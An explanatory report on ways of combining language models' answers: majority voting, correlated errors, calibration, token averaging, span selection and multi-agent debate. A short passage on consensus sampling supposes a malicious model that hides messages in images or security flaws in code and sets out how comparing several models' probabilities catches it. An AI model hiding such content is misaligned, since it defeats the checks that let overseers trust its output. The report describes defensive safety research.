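# Debate between language models as a way of combining their answers

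## What it means to combine several models' answers

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting one answer to a question from several language models, or from several runs of one model. Each participant, called an agent in the literature, writes an answer, reads what the others wrote, and answers again, for one or more rounds. There are two simpler alternatives. One generates a single text by averaging the models' probabilities for each next word. The other has every agent answer independently, then takes a vote on the final answers. Voting is the natural comparison for debate because it also uses several agents, but they don't read each other's answers.

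### Tokens, samples and votes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If a model assigns a 70% probability to "Canberra" and 20% to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", about one run in five will name Sydney, and the rest of that text will continue from there. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Bradley (2024) points out in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that at any positive temperature, asking the same question repeatedly gives a distribution of answers.

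Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many responses to each question, and took the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This is a majority vote only in a loose sense, since the winning answer may have less than half the votes. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% right with a vote over 40 samples. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the gain was much smaller, from 79.0% to 80.7%.

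Self-consistency assumes that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. It also needs answers that a program can count, so Wang and colleagues restricted it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They suggested that using it on free text would first require some measure of whether two texts agree.

Why voting should help at all is an old question. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority of jurors reaches the right verdict when each juror is right with the same probability and none influences another. Take five independent agents and a two-way question on which each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

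- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 68% of the time. With 25 such agents the figure rises to 85%, and it approaches 100% as more are added. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. For example, if five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, a majority of them is right only 32% of the time.

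With more than two options, the right answer only needs more votes than the most popular wrong one. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) derives the accuracy an agent needs from how its errors are spread. On a four-way question with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, anything above 25% is enough. If every error lands on the same wrong option, the agent must be right more than half the time. It therefore matters a good deal whether mistakes scatter, as Wang and colleagues hoped they would.

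The probability in Condorcet's theorem applies to a single question, while a benchmark score is an average over many. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) also points out this difference. Suppose that agents are right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-way questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Their average is 60%, as before. A majority vote of five agents raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 58%. The vote is slightly less accurate than one agent, even though the agents answered every question independently. As more votes are added, accuracy approaches 100% on the easy half, 0% on the hard half and 50% overall.

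### When agents make the same mistakes

In that last example the agents' errors are correlated. If one agent is wrong, the question is probably hard, and the others are probably wrong too. The usual measure is a correlation coefficient, ρ (rho), which is 0 if one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely, and 1 if all agents are always right or wrong together.

Correlation makes a vote worth less than its size suggests, and survey statistics has a formula for how much less. Score each agent 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the chance of a right answer. The average score of n independent agents has variance p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as agents join. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1), because every pair's shared error adds to the noise. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of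 votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as "the number of independent draws whose mean has the same variance". With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five agents count as 5/3, or 1.67, independent draws, and a hundred count as 1.98. The value approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at this correlation no number of agents counts as more than 2.

The formula measures how steady the average vote is, which is not enough to determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose five agents give one shared answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, and each is right 60% of the time on both halves. Their correlation ρ is exactly 0.5. The majority is right on 60% of the shared half and 68% of the independent half, or 64% overall. Another pattern of dependence with the same ρ can give a different figure, and in the easy-and-hard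 example above, where ρ is 0.375, voting lowered accuracy. The effective number is still a good indication of when extra agents add little.

Measured correlations between real models are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation over 1,000 items was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 votes, and a larger panel whose members were equally alike could not exceed about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes would have reached roughly 94%. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the truth and drew a third of the items from those on which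 the annotators disagreed most. However, sorting the items by human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten, leaving most of it unexplained. In a more applied setting, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, very close to the figure in the worked example.

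The coefficient ρ measures whether agents fail on the same questions, but not whether they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the latter for several hundred models. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-way questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after an adjustment for shared origin. This is a problem for anyone assembling a group, because the most accurate models are the obvious candidates. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019) makes a similar point about voters in general, that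 the competence and independence required by a jury theorem are in tension.

Voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. In an October 2026 test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, though identifying the best model requires questions with known answers. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of 15 agents guessing blindly between four options would be right 98.7% of the time. Still, a minority may have a good reason for its right answer, and a vote ignores that reason because it counts only the answers. The case for debate is that the minority's reasons might change the majority's answer.

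### Accuracy, truthfulness and calibration

A combined answer can be better in at least three ways, and a method may improve one without the others. Two of these are accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly, and truthfulness, which is the avoidance of false assertions and applies to every sentence of a text. An agent that replies "I don't know" loses accuracy but asserts nothing false, while one that reaches the right number through an invented fact answers correctly but makes a false assertion. The difference is largest in free text such as a biography, where ten claims may be true and two false, and where there is no final answer to vote on.

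Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated agent gives 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The confidence may be a percentage that the agent states, or one that a user infers from token probabilities or from the split of a vote. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. For 100 answers in two groups:

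| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. It uses the absolute value of each gap, so overconfidence in the first row and underconfidence in the second do not cancel.

An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. If the same agent attached 74% confidence to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero because 74 of them are right, but its confidence would not help pick out the 26 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found this problem with PaLM-540B. The model assigned nearly equal length-adjusted probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so weighting the votes by probability worked no better than counting them. They described the model as poorly calibrated, but they had mainly observed that its probabilities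 did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The split of a vote has to be converted before it can be read as a probability of being right. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance falls to 84.5%, which is still far above the winning side's 57% share of the votes. Vote shares can also overstate the chance of being right when errors are correlated. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been almost certain to be right.

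### Two purposes of debate

Debate entered AI research as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. Training on this game should reward honesty if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical claim.

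"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a count of the prime numbers up to a limit too large for any judge to check directly. If Alice gives a false total, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and Bob identifies that half. She splits it, he points again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can settle. The only experiment in the paper was far simpler. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, each arguing for its own label, and with six pixels shown, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

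Theoretical work on this kind of oversight has continued. The 2018 scheme assumed that an honest debater could simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that need only a polynomial number of steps, even for systems with random behaviour. In 2026, the Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

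Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, aimed instead to get a better joint answer from existing models, so their agents revise toward a common answer rather than compete for a judge's verdict. Their agents debate every question, whereas Irving and colleagues meant debate chiefly for training, after which a system could answer without it. Du and colleagues report cases in which all the agents began with wrong answers and still arrived at the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have produced.

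Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of debate. Some studies require the agents to reach a consensus, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. In peer debate, agents answer a question, read each other's full responses and revise their own answers. In judged debate, agents argue for opposed answers and a separate judge, human or model, chooses between them. This report is about peer debate as a way to reach a better answer, and it covers judged debate where a judge picks the final answer.

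## Choosing what to combine: next tokens, final answers or whole texts

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods of combining models by when they do it. Before any model writes, a program called a router can send each question to the model that seems best suited to it. While the models write, a program can merge their probabilities for each next token, or choose between fragments a few words long. After they finish, it can take a vote on their final answers or, as in debate, pass their whole texts around for criticism. Merging earlier uses more of what each model computes but preserves less of its separate reasoning.

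### Averaging the next token

In token-level ensembling, several models write a single text together. They repeat four steps for each token:

1. Every model reads the same prefix, which is the question plus the text so far.
2. Every model assigns a probability to each token that could come next.
3. A program averages these probabilities.
4. The program picks one token, usually the one with the highest average, and adds it to the prefix for all the models.

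With n models, the average for a token w is

p(w | prefix) = λ₁p₁(w | prefix) + λ₂p₂(w | prefix) + … + λₙpₙ(w | prefix)

where pᵢ is model i's probability and λᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the usual choice is to make them equal.

Averaging the models' probabilities takes into account how confident each model is, which a vote ignores. Suppose three models choose between two options. Two give the right option a probability of 45%, and the third gives it 95%. The wrong option wins a vote by two to one, but the right option has the higher average probability, at 62%. This is an advantage only if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

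An invented example shows how averaging can go wrong. After the First World War, the Allies signed a peace treaty with the Ottoman Empire at Sèvres in 1920. It never came into force, and a second treaty was signed at Lausanne in 1923. Two models continue the sentence "The peace treaty was signed in", which could refer to either treaty. For simplicity, each year and each place name is a single token.

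| Next token | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1920" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "1923" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "Sèvres" after "1920 at" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| "Lausanne" after "1920 at" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| "Lausanne" after "1923 at" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the ensemble picks the most likely token at each step, it takes the year from model A and the place from model B and writes "1920 at Lausanne", which is false. If each model had picked tokens this way on its own, A would have written "1920 at Sèvres" and B "1923 at Lausanne", both of which are true.

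The alternative is to average the probabilities of whole texts. This means multiplying each model's own probabilities along the sentence first, and averaging the results afterwards:

| Sentence | Model A | Model B | Average over whole texts | Product of the token averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1920 at Sèvres" | 0.495 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.195 |
| "1920 at Lausanne" | 0.405 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.405 |
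| "1923 at Lausanne" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Averaged over whole texts, "1923 at Lausanne" comes first. The last two columns differ because a mixture over whole texts reweights each model by how well it predicted the prefix. After a given prefix, the weight of model i becomes

λᵢpᵢ(prefix) / (λ₁p₁(prefix) + … + λₙpₙ(prefix))

Model A gave "1920" a probability of 0.9 and model B gave it 0.3. Token averaging still weights the models equally once the text contains "1920", so B has as much influence as A over where the 1920 treaty was signed, even though B gave 1920 a low probability. Reweighting the models by the probability each gave "1920" raises A's weight to 0.9/1.2, or 75%, and lowers B's to 25%. The probability of "Lausanne" after "1920 at" then falls from 0.675 to 0.56.

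Reweighting alone would not have corrected the sentence, because "Lausanne" is still the most likely continuation of "1920 at", with a probability of 0.56. A program that picks the most likely token at each step would therefore write the same false sentence. It would choose the true one only if it compared complete sentences. No program can list every possible text, but it can have each model write a few candidates and then have all the models score all of them.

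Pooling over whole texts has its own weakness, because one model can determine the mixture almost entirely when the text is long. If one model gives every token a probability 10% higher than another model does, their weights differ by a factor of about 14,000 after 100 tokens. The larger weight reflects how well that model predicted the wording, which is only loosely related to whether it is right about the facts.

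### When models split words differently

The averaging formula requires all the models to choose from the same list of tokens, or vocabulary, but models from different developers rarely do. *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares the vocabularies of six models. The smallest had 32,000 tokens and the largest about 103,000, but only about 18,000 tokens appeared in all six. If one vocabulary contains "Sofia" and another contains only "So" and "fia", the second has no entry whose probability can be averaged with the first model's probability for "Sofia".

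A crude remedy is to match each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other model's vocabulary. Huang and colleagues tested one such method, MinED, and traced some of its failures. In one case, they asked two models which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States in December 1993. One model's most likely first token was "S" and the other's was "Sun", either of which could begin the correct answer, "Sunset Boulevard". MinED matched "Sun" to the token "un", which had the highest average probability, and the ensemble answered "unmasked". On GSM8K, MinED scored 18.5% with two models, while the better model alone scored 53.9%.

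Huang and colleagues' own method, DeePEn, compares tokens by meaning instead. Inside a language model each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that places tokens with similar uses close together. The embeddings of two models are not directly comparable, but similarities between tokens tend to carry over: if "Paris" lies close to "London" in one model, it probably does in the other. DeePEn uses the tokens that all the models share as reference points, called anchors, and proceeds as follows:

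1. For each model, it computes how similar every token is to every anchor. This gives a matrix R with one row per token. It rescales each row to add up to 1, so that unusual tokens, which resemble no anchor, do not end up with an empty profile.
2. At each step of writing, it multiplies the model's next-token probabilities p by the matrix. The result, r = pR, is a profile of similarities to the anchors, in a form common to all the models.
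3. It averages the profiles.
4. It searches for the set of probabilities over one model's vocabulary whose profile comes closest to the average. That model, called the main model, is the one that did best on a set of practice questions. The search starts from the main model's own probabilities and adjusts them a little at a time, usually in five steps.
5. It writes the token with the highest resulting probability.

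The search in the fourth step is approximate. More search steps brought the profiles closer together, but too many lowered accuracy, and the best step size varied by dataset.

### How much token averaging gains

Huang and colleagues compared DeePEn with a majority vote on four tests, using the four best of their six models on each. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three newer models: Qwen-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and GLM-4 9B. It also tested its own method, DDS, which lets each model finish a whole word before comparing probabilities. DDS then drops any model whose probabilities are far from the others' and averages the rest.

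| Source | Test | Best single model | Majority vote | DeePEn | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MMLU (exam questions) | 63.3 | 64.9 | 65.1 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | ARC-C (school science) | 75.8 | 78.4 | 78.7 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2 | 76.8 | 77.2 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | GSM8K (word problems) | 53.9 | 63.2 | 56.2 | – |
| Hao and colleagues | Four mathematics tests, average | 82.1 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
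| Hao and colleagues | Four common-sense tests, average | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Hao and colleagues | Four symbolic tests, average | 74.6 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 78.5 |

In Huang and colleagues' three multiple-choice tests, DeePEn and voting scored within half a point of each other. This is to be expected, because the models wrote no reasoning. The program took the option with the highest probability, so averaging amounted to a vote weighted by confidence. On GSM8K, where the models wrote solutions, voting scored seven points higher than DeePEn. When four models vote, each can reach an answer by its own route, whereas averaging their tokens produces a single shared solution. Combining voting with DeePEn did better still, at 65.3%.

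Voting no longer had an advantage on word problems with the newer models. In Hao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the best single model scored 82.3%, compared with 79.9% for voting, 82.1% for DeePEn and 85.1% for DDS. Each model contributed only one answer to the vote, so these figures do not show how a larger vote, such as self-consistency with dozens of samples, would have compared. DDS also assumes that right answers agree and wrong ones differ, which is doubtful given the shared wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found.

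The gains also depend on how good the weaker models are. When Huang and colleagues added models in descending order of accuracy, performance peaked at four or five models and then fell. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, tried four ways of matching vocabularies with the best two or three of five models. Their best single model scored 71.3% on MMLU, while the four plain two-model ensembles scored between 68.4% and 70.6%, so averaging with the second-best model lowered accuracy in every case.

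Zeng and colleagues attribute such failures to badly matched tokens and to unsure or mistaken models. Their correction, CoRE, reduces a token's influence if one model's probability for it is far from the average, and gives more weight to models that are confident and close to the others. CoRE helped most where the plain ensemble had done worst. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it raised a three-model MinED ensemble from 59.6% to 72.9%, slightly above the best single model's 72.1%. On MMLU, none of the ensembles matched the best single model, with or without CoRE.

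### Why long reasoning is harder

Most early successes of token averaging involved short answers. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, found that the same method could greatly reduce accuracy when models reason at length before answering. They tested UniTE, which averages the most likely tokens of every model at every step, on two models of similar ability, InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On a corrected version of MMLU, UniTE scored half a point above the better model with direct answers, but 3.5 points below it with written-out reasoning. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the better model scored 74.8% and UniTE 59.6%.

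Yun and colleagues trace much of the damage to split words. Suppose "So" has the highest average probability as the start of "Sofia", but one of the models always handles "Sofia" as a single token. That model must then continue from a fragment that rarely appeared in its training data, and its probabilities for the next token become unreliable. In one of their examples, the model produced a stray character, which entered the shared text and led to more stray characters. Such errors are more likely to occur in a solution of several hundred tokens than in a short answer, and each one stays in the prefix of every model.

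SAFE averages the models' token probabilities only where doing so is safe and useful. The best model, called the drafter, writes five tokens ahead, and the other models then read all five in one pass to find where to average. SAFE allows averaging only where the preceding text ends at a token boundary for every model. If the drafter writes "Incorrect" as "Inc", "orr" and "ect" while another model treats it as one token, SAFE can't average in the middle of the word. It also skips any token on which the other models all agree with the drafter, or to which the models give an average probability above one half, because averaging would not change it. At the remaining places, SAFE averages the probabilities, replaces the drafter's token if another has a higher average, and lets the drafter continue from there.

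With SAFE, the same two models scored 77.4% on MATH500, and their predictions were averaged for only 3.8% of the tokens. SAFE is also nearly as fast as running one model, because only the drafter writes token by token. An older method called GaC, which averages only when the main model gives its preferred token a probability below 50%, had already avoided most of the harm, scoring 74.2% on MATH500. Adding SAFE to GaC raised the score to 76.0% and averaged predictions for fewer than 1% of tokens.

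Split words are probably not the whole explanation. Yun and colleagues also combined Qwen2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which split more than 99% of common English words the same way. UniTE still scored 80.0% on GSM8K, compared with 85.9% for the better model, and SAFE recovered only part of the loss. The word list doesn't cover numbers or formulas, so some mismatches may remain. The loss may also come from the problem in the treaty example, where one model began a statement and the other finished it, which can happen even if every token matches.

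The benefit of SAFE also depends on choosing models of similar ability. With two 32-billion-parameter models, GaC with SAFE scored 83.8% on the full corrected MMLU, below the better model's 84.5%. It matched the better model only after Yun and colleagues excluded the nine subjects, out of 30, in which one model led by more than ten points. They did not test reasoning models, which are trained to produce much longer chains of thought, so it is unknown whether SAFE still works at that length.

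### Choosing between fragments

Span-level ensembling falls between merging tokens and comparing finished texts. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each model writes a short fragment, every model scores all the fragments, and the program adds the best one to the shared text before the next round. The score is usually perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the text's tokens. Some methods fix the fragment's length, for example at four words, while Cool-Fusion lets each model write until it reaches a word boundary that all the models share.

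Fragments consist of whole words, so a program can pass them between models as ordinary text without matching the models' vocabularies. In the treaty example, fragments long enough to contain both the year and the place would also have prevented the error. Model A would have proposed "1920 at Sèvres" and model B "1923 at Lausanne", and the two models together rate the second higher. Neither would have proposed "1920 at Lausanne". But one-word fragments would have allowed the same mistake as tokens.

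Fragment length therefore matters, and Chen and colleagues consider the current rules for setting it too simple. Yun and colleagues object that models can't correct each other within a fragment, so the method loses some of the detail in their token probabilities. Process-level ensembling is a coarser version for step-by-step problems. Several models each propose a next step, and a separately trained scoring model chooses the best one.

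### Accepting or rejecting whole texts

A system can also use several models' probabilities to decide whether to release a text at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose this in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* for cases where some of the models may be unsafe and nobody knows which. A malicious model might, for instance, hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program, and inspecting the output can't reliably reveal either. But the malicious model would give that output a much higher probability than the other models would.

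Suppose there are k models, of which at least s are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and has it write a complete text. All k models then compute their probabilities for that text, and the algorithm accepts it with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

A text almost always passes if every model assigns it about the same probability, and usually fails if one model assigns it a much higher probability than the others do. After a rejection the algorithm tries again, up to R times, and then declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. If those models each produce something unsafe once in a million attempts and R is 10, the chance is at most one in 100,000.

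The treaty example shows that safety in this sense is different from accuracy. With two models and s = 1, the chance that a sentence passes in a given attempt equals the smaller of its two probabilities: 0.03 for "1920 at Sèvres", 0.27 for "1920 at Lausanne" and 0.10 for "1923 at Lausanne". The algorithm gives no answer in 60% of single attempts. When it does answer, it gives the false sentence, "1920 at Lausanne", about two-thirds of the time, because the models' probabilities overlap most on that sentence. The guarantee still holds, since each model on its own would have written the false sentence at least 27% of the time.

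The need for overlap also limits the method's use for long texts. Two good models may word the same explanation so differently that each gives the other's version a negligible probability, and the algorithm would then almost never answer. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short, tightly specified answers. Their experiments used strings of random bits and generated images, and measured risk rather than accuracy. With 30 image prompts, the algorithm never released a picture containing a hidden message. It declined 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and none when allowed four. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a variant that always answers.

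### Tokens, votes and debate compared

The table below compares token averaging with the two methods that combine finished work. The figures are for three agents that each write 500 tokens per response. The debate has an opening round and two rounds of revision.

| | Token averaging | Answer voting | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access required | Next-token probabilities of every model | Text only | Text only |
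| Free-form output | Yes | Only with a way to compare texts | Yes, but something must turn the last texts into one |
| Reasons open to inspection | One merged text | Separate texts, ignored by the vote | Separate texts and replies to them |
| Independent contributions | Only for the first token | Throughout | Only in the opening round |
| Cost | 1,500 next-token predictions for one 500-token text | 1,500 tokens written | 4,500 tokens written, about 9,000 read |
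| What remains of uncertainty | Probabilities at each token, if saved | The split of the vote | The opening split and later changes, if saved |

The choice often depends on how much access one has to the models. Averaging next-token probabilities is impossible with a commercial service that returns only text, and awkward with one that reports just a few of the most likely tokens. It also requires control, at every step, over the text that each model continues. Votes and debates work with any service that accepts a prompt, so they can include models whose internal workings are secret.

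Token averaging can produce free-form text, which an ordinary vote can't handle. On two tests of general knowledge, Huang and colleagues replaced the vote with a rule that chose the answer whose spelling was most similar to the others. On TriviaQA this was no better than the best single model, at 74.3%, while DeePEn scored 75.7%. Comparing spelling can match two versions of a name, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two essays. In a debate, agents can revise an essay in response to criticism, although they may finish with several good essays instead of one.

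Debate keeps the best record of the reasons for an answer. In the treaty example, voting produces a tie between two true sentences. In a debate, each model would receive the other's sentence, and one model's reply might include the fact that there were two treaties, which a reader could then check. Token averaging leaves only the false sentence, with no sign that its year and place came from different models. A merged chain of reasoning has the same problem, since it may contain steps that no single model would have put together.

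Voting is the only one of the three methods in which no agent influences another, although their errors may still be correlated. In token averaging, the models compute their probabilities separately, but from the second token onwards they all continue a text that they produced together. In a debate, the agents answer independently in the first round and then read each other's answers. An agent that then changes its answer may be responding to a good argument or just to the number of agents that disagree with it, so agreement among five agents at the end of a debate is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among five at the start.

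The amount of reading in a debate rises quickly with the number of agents. In each of the two later rounds, three agents each read three texts of 500 tokens, for a total of 4,500 tokens per round. Over both rounds, six agents would read 36,000 tokens instead of 9,000, while the amount of writing would only double. Models read text much faster than they write it because they can process many tokens in one pass. Token averaging involves about as many predictions as a vote, but the models have to run together and synchronize at every token, whereas models that vote can run at different times on different machines. A fair comparison of debate with voting has to give both the same budget, as a later section discusses.

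All three methods can easily lose information about uncertainty. Once the ensemble in the treaty example has written "1920", both models continue with that year fixed, and the text doesn't show that "1923" had an average probability of 40%. That figure can still be recovered if the probabilities were saved. The split of a vote is easier to record and interpret. A debate that ends unanimously may have begun with an even split, which is visible only if the opening answers were recorded.

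There is little direct evidence on whether token averaging or debate is more accurate. Huang, Hao, Yun and Zeng, with their respective colleagues, compare token-level methods with single models, other token-level methods and, in some cases, votes or rankings of finished answers, but none includes debate. Hao and colleagues criticise debate for relying on one agent to supply a strong correct answer and convince the rest. They don't test this claim, and in some of Du and colleagues' debates the agents all began with wrong answers but ended with the right one, which is evidence against it. Chen and colleagues argue that finer-grained methods have more potential because they use more of each model's information, but they offer no measurements comparing token averaging with debate.

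*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, but it studies diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in a flexible order instead of strictly from left to right. Two such models scored 83.5% on GSM8K when a program repeatedly gave both of them the more promising of their unfinished texts, and 80.3% when it chose between their finished answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, sharing unfinished texts scored 54.3% and choosing between finished answers scored 55.5%, but the better model alone scored 61.6%. The models did not criticise each other's work, so this was not a debate either. Gains reported in separate papers can't substitute for a direct comparison, because they come from different models, prompts and questions. A useful test would compare averaging next-token predictions, voting on final answers and debating, with the same models,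 questions and amount of computation.

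## Running a debate round by round

Most peer debates follow the procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. All the agents are copies of one model, and none of them has a side to defend.

1. In round 0, each agent samples an answer to the question on its own.
2. The program copies each agent's whole response, including its reasoning, into the other agents' prompts.
3. Each agent writes a new response. For word problems, the prompt repeats the question and tells the agent to use the other solutions "as additional information".
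4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. The program reads the final answers from the last round. By then the agents usually agree, and if they don't, a majority vote can settle the matter.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. In round 0, agent 1 subtracts 35 in the wrong place, gets an equation it can't solve, and settles by trial and error on 40 rubies and 225 gems. Agent 2 answers 595. In round 1, agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 175 + 140 + 245 = 560. Agent 2 keeps its answer. In round 2, agent 1 also answers 595.

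The intermediate answer of 560 shows that revision, unlike voting, can produce an answer that neither agent had given before. Agent 1 adopted one correct step from agent 2 but kept its own mistake, so its new answer was also wrong. If the debate had stopped there, the two agents would still have disagreed. In its last response, agent 1 states that agent 2's figures are right but doesn't redo the calculation, so a reader can't tell whether it changed its answer because of agent 2's reasoning or just because agent 2 kept answering 595.

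### The 2023 results

Du and colleagues tested this procedure with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023, using three agents and two rounds. One test had 100 arithmetic expressions, each combining six random whole numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the other had 100 word problems from GSM8K. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how much a score would vary by chance.

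| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% ± 4.7 | 77.0% ± 4.2 |
| One agent criticising its own answer | 72.1% ± 4.5 | 75.0% ± 4.3 |
| Majority vote | 69.0% ± 4.6 | 81.0% ± 3.9 |
| Debate | 81.8% ± 2.3 | 85.0% ± 3.5 |

Debate had the highest score on both tests, but only the arithmetic result is clear. Debate beat voting on arithmetic by 12.8 points, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two scores are independent. On GSM8K it led by four points, with a standard error of about five, so chance could easily account for the lead. In a third test, the agents chose moves in 300 positions from grandmaster chess games, and debate again did better than voting, by roughly twice the standard error.

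Debate also used more calls to the model than voting did. A vote among three agents takes three responses per question. The debate took six if its two rounds include round 0, as the numbering in the treasure-chest example suggests, and nine if they don't. The benefit of reading other answers therefore can't be separated from that of more computation, which is why later researchers repeated the comparison with the same amount of computation for each method.

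These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models leave little room for improvement on such problems. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. One agent scored 94.4%, a vote among seven 94.8%, and a debate among three 93.2%.

### How many agents and rounds

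On the arithmetic test, Du and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of rounds up to about four and then levelled off, and that it also rose as they added agents. With five or more agents, the full responses no longer fitted into the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once, so they first had the model summarise the responses in a separate call. Summaries improved accuracy even when the number of agents stayed the same, so some of the apparent benefit of larger groups may have come from the summaries.

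Other studies disagree about the best number of agents and rounds. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes several systems that did best with three or four agents, and one that lost a good deal of accuracy when it grew from five to ten. Others were still improving with eight or even twenty. Accuracy peaked after two rounds in one study and after three or four in several others, though few studies tested many more rounds than that. Many of the studies reported no standard errors, so some of these peaks may be noise. The systems also differed in their prompts, tasks and models, so there is no reason to expect the same number of agents or rounds to be best for all of them.

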